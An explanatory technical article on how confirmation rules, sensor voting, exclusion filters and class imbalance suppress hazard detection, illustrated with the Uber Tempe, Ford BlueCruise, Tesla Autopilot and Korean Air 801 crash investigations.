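Requiring three detections in a row reduces the distance left for braking by about 5 metres for the easy object and about 40 metres for the hard one. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres during each second of delay, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 23 metres. A car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle therefore hits it at about 35 mph if it brakes one second late.

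A rule that never confirms the hardest targets can still have a short average delay if the average leaves out the targets it missed. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) calculates the mean time to confirm a track only from simulation runs in which confirmation happened, so readers also need the probability of confirmation, which it reports separately.

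### When errors repeat from frame to frame

A simple way to model repeated errors, such as those caused by an overhead sign, is to suppose that, with probability r, a single result holds for all three frames, and that otherwise the frames are independent. The chance of three detections in a row is then

r·p + (1 − r)·p³,

and r is also the correlation between any two frames.

| Correlation between frames | False-alarm rate | Recall, easy object | Recall, hard object |
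| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 167 | 83% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% | 40% |

A correlation of just 0.1 makes false alarms a thousand times as common as a calculation that assumes independence predicts, but barely improves recall. At that correlation, waiting for five frames instead of three leaves the false-alarm rate at about 1 in 1,000, because the remaining false alarms are the ones that repeat. But it reduces recall from 75% to 62% on the easy object and from 10% to 5% on the hard one.

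Real detectors repeat their errors. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a distant car that a detector using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, lost for three frames and then found again. If misses are independent and each has a 5% chance, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. If misses tend to persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. In another scene, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together produced repeated false detections of a vehicle. The detector gave each one a confidence of only about 15%, but in a simplified calculation that treats them as independent, four of them raise the probability of a vehicle to 99.8%.

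Motro and Ghosh improved their tracker by having it follow suspected false objects as well as real ones. This raised a standard tracking score, where 100 is perfect, from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. The tracker assumes that false detections rarely move and rarely survive a change in viewing angle. The first assumption is riskier, since a stopped car doesn't move either. The second suggests that a look from a different position is more useful than another look from the same one.

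Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much extra frames help on a related task. Their monitor watches a lidar detector's internal activity for signs that it has missed an object, since a miss otherwise gives the car no warning. At 95% recall, the monitor raised false alarms on 82.6% of harmless frames when it used one frame and 77.4% when it used eight frames over 3.5 seconds. If the scores followed bell curves and the eight frames were independent, the rate would have fallen to about 42%. Some of the gap may arise because an object the detector misses now was not necessarily missed three seconds earlier.

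The correlation between errors also changes with conditions, so no single test can establish it for all of them. *The missing link* (2021) argues that safety cases should link single-frame errors to sequences of errors separately for each condition, such as rain. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that overestimates of distance are positively correlated unless there are strong arguments against it.

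### Requiring two sensors to agree

A system with two sensors can require both to detect something before it acts (an AND rule) or act when either does (an OR rule). If the sensors are independent and have recalls R₁ and R₂, the system's recall is R₁R₂ under AND and 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) under OR. The same formulas apply to false-alarm rates. The table uses the detector from the earlier example for every sensor, with results for a correlation of 0.6 in brackets.

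| Rule | False-alarm rate | Recall, easy object | Recall, hard object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| Both of two (AND) | 0.01% (0.6%) | 81% (86%) | 16% (30%) |
| Either of two (OR) | 2.0% (1.4%) | 99% (94%) | 64% (50%) |
| Two of three | 0.03% (0.6%) | 97% (93%) | 35% (38%) |

The 0.6 comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), in which Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks. Even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6. Simulating different sensors by viewing three-dimensional digits from several directions reduced the correlation but didn't remove it. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit, so the correlation between their errors is probably lower than 0.6.

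AND rules have another problem when the sensors are of different types, because an object can be easy for one to detect and hard for the other. If radar detects an unlit car 90% of the time, a camera detects it 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, an AND rule detects the car 9% of the time and an OR rule 91%. An AND rule can never detect an object more often than the weaker sensor does, so it is likely to miss a hazard that is visible mainly to one sensor, as the one in the Philadelphia crash may have been.

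Simple voting rules also ignore how strong each sensor's evidence is. If the sensors are independent, their evidence can be combined with Bayes' rule by multiplying the likelihood ratios. Suppose the radar reading is 1,000 times as likely with a hazard as without one, and the camera reading is half as likely. The combined ratio is 500, which justifies braking if the threshold that best balances false alarms against missed hazards is 100. A rule that requires both sensors to report a hazard would still prevent braking, because the camera reading is weak evidence against one.

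Voting between three sensors is a compromise. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the approach behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In their simplified design, the camera, lidar and radar channels can each request emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two do. One faulty channel can then neither cause braking nor prevent it. If the channels miss a pedestrian with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their misses are independent, the vote fails with probability

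p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

If three channels miss hazards independently, at illustrative rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, at least two of them will miss the same hazard in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. If a shared cause also blinded two channels in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be about ten times as high. Heavy rain is an obvious candidate. In Werling and colleagues' example, the system watches for extreme weather and responds by handing over to the driver or carrying out a safe manoeuvre.

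The way a system combines its sensors can also remove their independence. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the world gives overlapping but not independent views. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a monitor that excludes inconsistent perception models from later processing. This guards against a faulty model, but it could also exclude the only one that has detected a rare hazard. However, the design keeps a separate path without AI as a fallback.

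### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstruct the software's behaviour from Uber's data. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

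| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static | History lost |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Same class, so history available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | History lost at each change |
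| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static | History lost |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Same class, so history available |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | History lost; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppression ends; alert sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |
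| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

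When Uber's software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

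After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were also off. They switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. This removed a backup, although it wasn't done to reduce false alarms.

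The remaining safeguard was the operator, and the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. She was supposed to take over during the one-second delay, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

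The NTSB also said that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash by leading to poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against operator complacency. Two other factors contributed: the pedestrian was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

### How much the delay mattered

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might just have avoided the crash, but a low-speed impact is more likely because brakes take a moment to build up force. When suppression ended, only about 3.5 metres remained, and full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 36 mph.

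Volvo's simulations also suggest that braking around then could still have helped. The factory system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, in which a standard XC90 avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

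Even without the one-second delay, Uber's software would not have braked fully. It limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. By design, the software would not have braked even that hard, because it could not prevent the crash within its limits. Removing only the delay would therefore probably have changed little, apart from sounding the alert a second earlier, and the operator looked up about a second before impact anyway.

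The NTSB took a similar view. It wrote that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected mainly to combining the delay with a design that would not brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

The tracking resets probably wasted more time than the delay, because the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency after first detecting the woman. Uber replayed the crash data with software from September 2018 and reported that the newer software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. At that distance, gentle braking of about 2.5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. The company's own simulation tested many changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

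Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and recognized that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks. Uber had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it, and the car could now brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car.

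According to the NTSB, Uber saw no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That suggests the delay may not have been necessary, but the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. They don't show how often the car would have braked for no reason at the 45 mph it was allowed to reach in Tempe.

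## Rules that exclude a kind of object or a place

An exclusion rule blocks every detection of a certain kind of object or in a certain place, however long the detection lasts. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was less strict, because a detection that lasted long enough could still get through. Designers exclude kinds of object that keep causing false alarms, as Ford did with stopped vehicles. They also exclude places, as US aviation officials did on the island of Guam.

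### Ford's rule for stopped vehicles

Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, has a rule that makes its adaptive cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, even when the sensors have detected them. BlueCruise also steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

NHTSA puts the limit at 62 mph and the NTSB at 65 mph. The lower figure is about 100 km/h, so Ford may have chosen it as a round metric number. Both cars in the fatal crashes of 2024 were going faster than 65 mph.

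The rule covers only vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving, so the cruise control can still respond if a car brakes to a halt in front of a Mach-E. It ignores a vehicle that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it, such as a broken-down car or the last car in a traffic jam around a bend.

Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped motorways, at up to 80 mph. Drivers there often exceed 62 mph, so the rule applies to much of the driving Ford built the feature for. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision avoidance system but, according to the NTSB, does not mention the rule.

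NHTSA collected 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents from owners of Fords and Lincolns with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. It noticed a trend of complaints that ACC had failed to react to stopped or slow vehicles. These owners often wrote that they had expected the car to slow down, and that they or the emergency brake had to intervene. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these incidents happened above 62 mph, so some may be ordinary misses unrelated to the rule.

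Ford says automatic emergency braking (AEB) still works above 62 mph, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima as *Hands free driving systems confuse drivers but carmakers push for more*. But Ford doesn't expect AEB to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night, so braking for one on a dark motorway is left to the driver.

### The sensor record from Philadelphia

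At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius was disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph, in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph, and killed the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra. The Mach-E's BlueCruise module kept the last two seconds of data. The distances in the second column are calculated from the Mach-E's speed, and the other columns come from the module.

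| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | What the combined camera and radar reported | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 64 and 57 m | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 | 13 m | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 6 m | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 | None |
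| 0 | 0 m | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0 | Warning requested, no braking |

Confidence runs from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The system therefore never came close to braking.

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Until then it may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's sensors and driver. The NTSB couldn't establish when the Genesis changed lanes, because the recording was too short.

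The second row is harder to excuse, because the system reported no vehicle ahead for at least a second although the Elantra was well within range. A camera image stored one second before impact shows a car about 30 metres away. The camera was working, but its software did not recognise a threat.

The NTSB thinks that most likely only the radar detected the Elantra, which may not have been enough for emergency braking. It adds that manufacturers in general may delay or even deny braking for stationary vehicles that only the radar detects, but it did not confirm this from the car's software. The NTSB also describes Ford's forward collision warning as able to act on radar alone for moving objects, yet here the car requested a warning about a stationary one. Either the warning can use radar alone in more cases than that description suggests, or the camera had contributed something by then.

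The cruise-control rule probably made no difference in the final two seconds, because the system reported no stationary vehicle until the car was about 13 metres away, when ACC could have done almost nothing. The radar may have detected the Elantra earlier and the software may have discarded the echo, but the module stored only the combined result, not the raw echoes, so its data can't confirm this. If the system had recognised the Elantra two seconds before impact, when the car was 64 metres away, full braking at 1 g would have stopped the car in about 55 metres.

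### San Antonio, where nothing hid the car

Eight days earlier, another Mach-E in hands-free mode had hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, also at night. The Honda's driver died. This crash is a better test of Ford's rule because nothing seems to have blocked the view. The road was straight and lit, and a driver could see the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away, a distance the Ford would cover in 12 seconds at 75 mph. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

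If the Ford's sensors had reported the Honda at 190 metres, fairly gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared would have stopped the car just in time. At 100 metres, the same braking would have reduced the impact speed from 75 mph to about 51 mph. Under Ford's rule, ACC would have done nothing in either case.

Braking harder can save lives even if it starts later. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. It cites crash research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

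Nobody knows whether the sensors reported the Honda. The BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power. Other modules show that AEB was switched on and did not request braking, but not what the camera or radar detected. Ford's rule barred ACC from responding to the Honda, but it is unknown whether ACC would have responded without the rule.

### What the NTSB blamed, and how Ford replied

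The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond. In San Antonio the driver was probably following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second in total, in three short glances. The car had alerted him twice in the last half minute to look up. In Philadelphia the driver was drunk and probably using her phone. She held it in line with the road, where the car's camera couldn't distinguish looking at a phone from looking ahead.

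For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB lists as a contributing factor the inability of Ford's partial automation, including AEB, "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". For Philadelphia, it lists the driver's speed and the way Ford had integrated its speed-limiting feature, which let the car travel far above the limit. Neither list includes the cruise-control rule. The NTSB recommends keeping AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running, controlling speed more tightly, and monitoring drivers better. It doesn't recommend that Ford remove the cruise-control rule.

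This doesn't show that the rule played no part. BlueCruise depends on the driver to supervise it, so the NTSB will name the driver as the probable cause of almost any crash that an attentive driver could have avoided. The NTSB also attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation, and it notes that drivers learn what such a system can do mainly by using it. ACC slows for moving traffic many times on an ordinary trip, but a driver may go months without approaching a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, and so without learning that ACC doesn't respond to it.

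Ford had reason to doubt how well drivers would compensate for such gaps. In a 2019 study of the product that became BlueCruise, 60% of drivers wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back after leaving its lane, according to the Wall Street Journal article. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts. Ford says it improved the system before launch, and that nearly all its test drivers understood the critical features after one session. But the system gives no takeover alert for an object it has not recognised, so drivers may get no prompt when there is a stopped car on the motorway.

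Ford denies that its cruise-control design caused or contributed to either crash. It told the Journal that the crashes show that all drivers, human or machine, need adequate time to perceive, classify, confirm and react. This argument fits the Philadelphia crash, where another car may have hidden the Elantra until late, but it is weaker for the San Antonio crash, where the view was clear for 12 seconds.

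Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that, after the NTSB's March 2026 meeting, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor. The first claim can be true and still leave much unresolved, because an exclusion rule is not an equipment failure, and the system did what Ford had designed it to do. Ford also maintains, according to Noble, that how AEB functioned was not a factor in either crash, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's list of contributing factors for San Antonio.

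NHTSA examined the rule more directly, in an initial investigation that it opened in April 2024 and upgraded in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then it had found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. It wrote that limits in detecting stationary vehicles, at highway speed and at night, "appear to be factors" in the collisions under investigation.

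In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA then asked Ford to justify every design choice that restricts braking by speed or type of hazard. Ford had to explain how it chose any speed thresholds, what alternatives it considered and what it had changed since. The deadline was 6 August (Ford Authority, 2025). Ford's answers could show whether the 62 mph limit came from measured rates of false braking or from judgement. Noble described the investigation as still under way after the NTSB's meeting, and neither a recall nor a closing report had followed by early December 2026.

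By then Ford's customers had driven more than a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That total doesn't show whether the rule is a good trade-off, which depends on how often the cars would have braked for bridges and signs without it, and how often drivers had to deal with stopped vehicles because of it. Other designs seem possible. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, now assesses how cruise control approaches a stationary car at up to 130 km/h, so its testers evidently think the task is achievable.

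### Tesla's crashes into stationary objects

The most explicit link between a Tesla crash and a filter comes from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, not an investigator. In May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove under a lorry's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver died. When someone asked on Twitter why the radar had not detected the trailer, Musk answered that radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking.

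The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a sentence on Twitter rather than an analysis of the car's data. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed of its own towards or away from the car, so radar measures nearly the same closing speed for it as for a sign. A trailer's side also sits high above the road. In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

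In one of the crashes into emergency vehicles that followed, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked in a motorway lane in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The vehicle ahead had changed lanes a few seconds earlier, and the Tesla had sped up into the gap. It warned the driver about half a second before impact and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph without braking. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and to a design that let him disengage from driving. It did not establish that software had discarded an earlier detection of the fire engine.

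NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, and by June 2022 it had identified 16 crashes into stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In most of them the car issued a collision warning just before impact, and in about half it began emergency braking. So the sensors registered something in many of these crashes, but late. A filter on stationary radar echoes could produce this pattern, but so could a high confidence threshold, poor camera performance around flashing lights at night, or a vehicle ahead that blocked the view. NHTSA's published findings don't show which explanation is correct.

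NHTSA's findings focused on drivers. When it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it concluded that the system's controls on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen those controls. Tesla also began building cars without forward radar in 2021, and a radar filter cannot explain crashes involving those cars.

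In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge where a left-hand exit splits from the motorway. With no car ahead to follow, the Model X accelerated from 62 to 71 mph and hit a fixed object, the end of a concrete barrier. The state had not repaired the barrier's protective cushion after an earlier crash. The driver died. He had been playing a game on his phone, according to the NTSB's report on the Ford crashes.

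In its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the car's collision avoidance systems to detect the kind of barrier the car hit, and that they gave no warning and did not brake. The systems may have had no means of recognising a barrier, or they may have received its radar echo and discarded it as roadside clutter. Only the second would be suppression, and the NTSB did not show that the Tesla worked that way.

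Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, has had crashes similar to Tesla's. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The investigation is too recent to show whether filtering played any part.

### Tesla's whitelist of harmless places

In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla announced a narrower way to deal with bridges and overhead signs. Its cars would learn where the harmless objects were, so that they could trust the radar elsewhere. The Tesla statement that CleanTechnica quoted sets out the plan, which had four steps:

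1. At first the cars do nothing in response to radar alone. They just record the positions of road signs, bridges and other stationary objects.
2. Each car's computer works out when it would have braked, compares this with what the driver did, and uploads the result. Engineers call this shadow mode, because the detector runs on live data without controlling anything.
3. If several cars drive safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla adds that object to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of harmless objects and their locations.
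4. Once the data show that false braking would be rare, the cars begin to brake gently on radar alone, even if the camera has noticed nothing. The braking gets stronger as confidence rises, up to full force when the system is about 99.99% certain of a collision.

The whitelist makes radar miss far fewer hazards than Ford's rule does. Suppose a motorway has an overhead structure every 500 metres, and each entry on the list makes the car ignore stationary echoes along 20 metres of road. The list then covers 4% of the motorway. If stopped vehicles are spread evenly, radar misses 4% of them, rather than all of them as it would under a rule against all stationary objects. The whitelist also lets the car brake in places where it would otherwise have waited for the camera. The plan would probably have caught more hazards than it hid.

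The list becomes a problem when a real obstacle stands at a listed location. Several safe passes are good evidence that cars fit under a bridge, because its height won't change, but they are little help in predicting what will stop beneath it next week. The radars of 2016 could hardly distinguish a car stopped under a bridge from the bridge itself, so if the list works purely by location, the software discards both echoes.

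As Tesla described the plan, the camera could still trigger braking at a whitelisted bridge, because the whitelist applied only to braking on radar alone. But radar matters most when the camera fails, for example in fog. In those conditions, a driver approaching a whitelisted bridge would have no more protection than before the update.

A better list would store the strength of the usual echo at each place, so the radar could react to a change. Some air-traffic radars do something similar with their stored maps of clutter. This method would work for a car stopped under a thin sign. If the sign's echo is a tenth as strong as the car's, the car's arrival makes the total about eleven times as strong. The method would probably fail under a large bridge, though. If the bridge's echo is ten times as strong as the car's, the car adds only 10%, which is easy to lose in the normal variation from one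 approach to the next.

Temporary objects are another weakness of the whitelist. If a lorry breaks down partly in a lane and several Teslas steer safely around it before a tow truck arrives, the lorry meets the condition for being added. Unless something deletes the entry, cars will keep ignoring radar echoes from that spot, including those from the next vehicle that stops there. Tesla's statement described how objects are added to the list but not how they are removed.

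The Mountain View barrier illustrates a further problem, though the NTSB did not connect that crash with the whitelist. Many cars passed the barrier safely every day, so it is the sort of object that Tesla's condition would have admitted to the whitelist if the radar had logged it. Those passes showed that the barrier was harmless to cars that stayed in their lanes, but they could not reveal the danger to a car that Autopilot steered out of its lane, as happened in the crash.

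It's unclear how far Tesla carried the plan out. In May 2021 it stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built for North America, so a list of radar objects was useless for those cars.

### The altitude warning on Guam

An exclusion by place silenced a warning before one fatal crash, and the investigators said so in their statement of cause. In the early hours of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, was approaching Guam's airport in darkness and rain. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, levelling off at published altitudes. They went down too early, and the aircraft hit Nimitz Hill about 3 nautical miles short of the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

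Air traffic controllers on Guam had a tool meant for this situation, the minimum safe altitude warning system. Its software takes the altitude that an aircraft's transponder sends to the radar and compares it with stored minimum altitudes for the area. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts the controller with a sound and a message on the screen. The controller then has to warn the crew.

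Systems that warn of low-flying aircraft easily produce nuisance alarms because every landing aircraft has to fly low. The NTSB's report *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had inhibited the system on Guam because of numerous nuisance alarms. The inhibited zone had a radius of 54 nautical miles, while the system's whole coverage had a radius of 55.

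The zone therefore took up 96% of the covered area, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide, far out over the ocean, where there are no hills. The equipment was still running, but for practical purposes Guam had no altitude warning. The software with the large zone went into service in February 1995, two and a half years before the crash. An FAA evaluation noted the inhibition in July 1995, but the agency did not correct it.

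A simulation after the accident showed that the system, working as originally intended, would have alerted the approach controller 64 seconds before impact. By then the crew had switched to the airport tower's frequency, so the approach controller would have had to contact the tower controller, who would have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time to relay the warning and for the pilots to respond.

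That conclusion assumes that two controllers and a tired crew would all have reacted promptly, so it is a judgement about likelihood. But even if relaying the alert had taken half a minute, the crew would have had about five times as long to climb away as they had in the actual flight. The first officer called for the crew to abandon the approach only about six seconds before impact.

The NTSB put the main blame on the captain, who failed to brief and fly the approach properly, and on the first officer and flight engineer, who failed to monitor him. It listed the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training as contributing to these failures. It also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning system and managing it poorly. The link between suppression and a crash is much firmer here than in the Ford or Tesla investigations, because the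 investigators knew what the system would have done if it had not been inhibited.

A much smaller zone might have kept this warning and still removed many of the nuisance alarms. At about 150 knots, the aircraft would have covered about 2.7 nautical miles in 64 seconds, so the alert would have come when it was roughly 6 nautical miles from the airport. A zone with a 5-nautical-mile radius around the airport would have taken up less than 1% of the system's coverage. The hill that the aircraft hit lies inside such a zone, but the alert would have sounded before the aircraft entered the zone.

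## How trained models learn to ignore rare hazards

Anyone who read the settings of Guam's warning system could see the inhibited zone. A neural network can miss a kind of hazard almost as completely without any such setting, because its behaviour comes from its training data. Developers choose the training examples, their labels and the measure used to pick the final version, and each choice can unintentionally lower the scores the network gives to rare hazards.

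### How rarity enters the score

A network that separates hazards from harmless inputs usually produces a number called a logit, which a standard formula turns into a probability. With two classes, the logit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a hazard to the probability of no hazard. The usual training method rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the training data. A model that matches them well is called calibrated. When a calibrated model gives inputs a 20% chance of being hazards, about 20% of them are.

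By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a calibrated model are

log-odds = log[p(x | hazard) / p(x | no hazard)] + log[P(hazard) / P(no hazard)].

The first term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures the evidence in the input. The second term depends only on the base rate in the training data. If one training example in 10,000 is a hazard, the second term is about −9.2 for every input. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so an input reaches 50% only if its likelihood ratio is about 10,000 to 1 in favor of a hazard.

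Many classifiers use 50% as their default cut-off. This is correct under the cost-optimal rule if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. A team that keeps the default is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

The table shows the effect of this on the earlier invented detector, in which 1% of hazards are a rare kind that resembles harmless inputs. It assumes one hazard per 10,000 inputs and a 50% cut-off, first with the offset of −9.2 and then without it.

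| | With the offset | Without the offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score needed for an alarm | 4.34 | 2.46 |
| False alarms per real hazard | 0.07 | 69 |
| Recall, common kind | 74% | 99% |
| Recall, rare kind | 1% | 32% |

With the offset, the detector produces almost no false alarms but misses 99% of the rare hazards, which is close to what an exclusion rule would do. The model's probabilities correctly reflect how rare the hazards are, but the cut-off is wrong if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Removing the offset raises the number of false alarms a thousandfold, so a team that removes it may soon want to restore it.

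### Remedies for imbalance and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to give hazards more weight in training. Multiplying the penalty for errors on hazards by w adds log w to the log-odds, so a weight of 9,999 cancels the offset in the example. The output can then mislead anyone who reads it as a probability, because an input that scores 50% has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a hazard. Each hazard also counts as much as 9,999 harmless examples, so a single harmless example mislabelled as a hazard can distort the model.

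Logit adjustment corrects the scores instead. Developers train the model as usual, then subtract the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out the derivation. According to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), this adjustment minimises the average error per class, counting a rare class as much as a common one. In the example, this means treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be as wrong as a ratio of 1, so somebody still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

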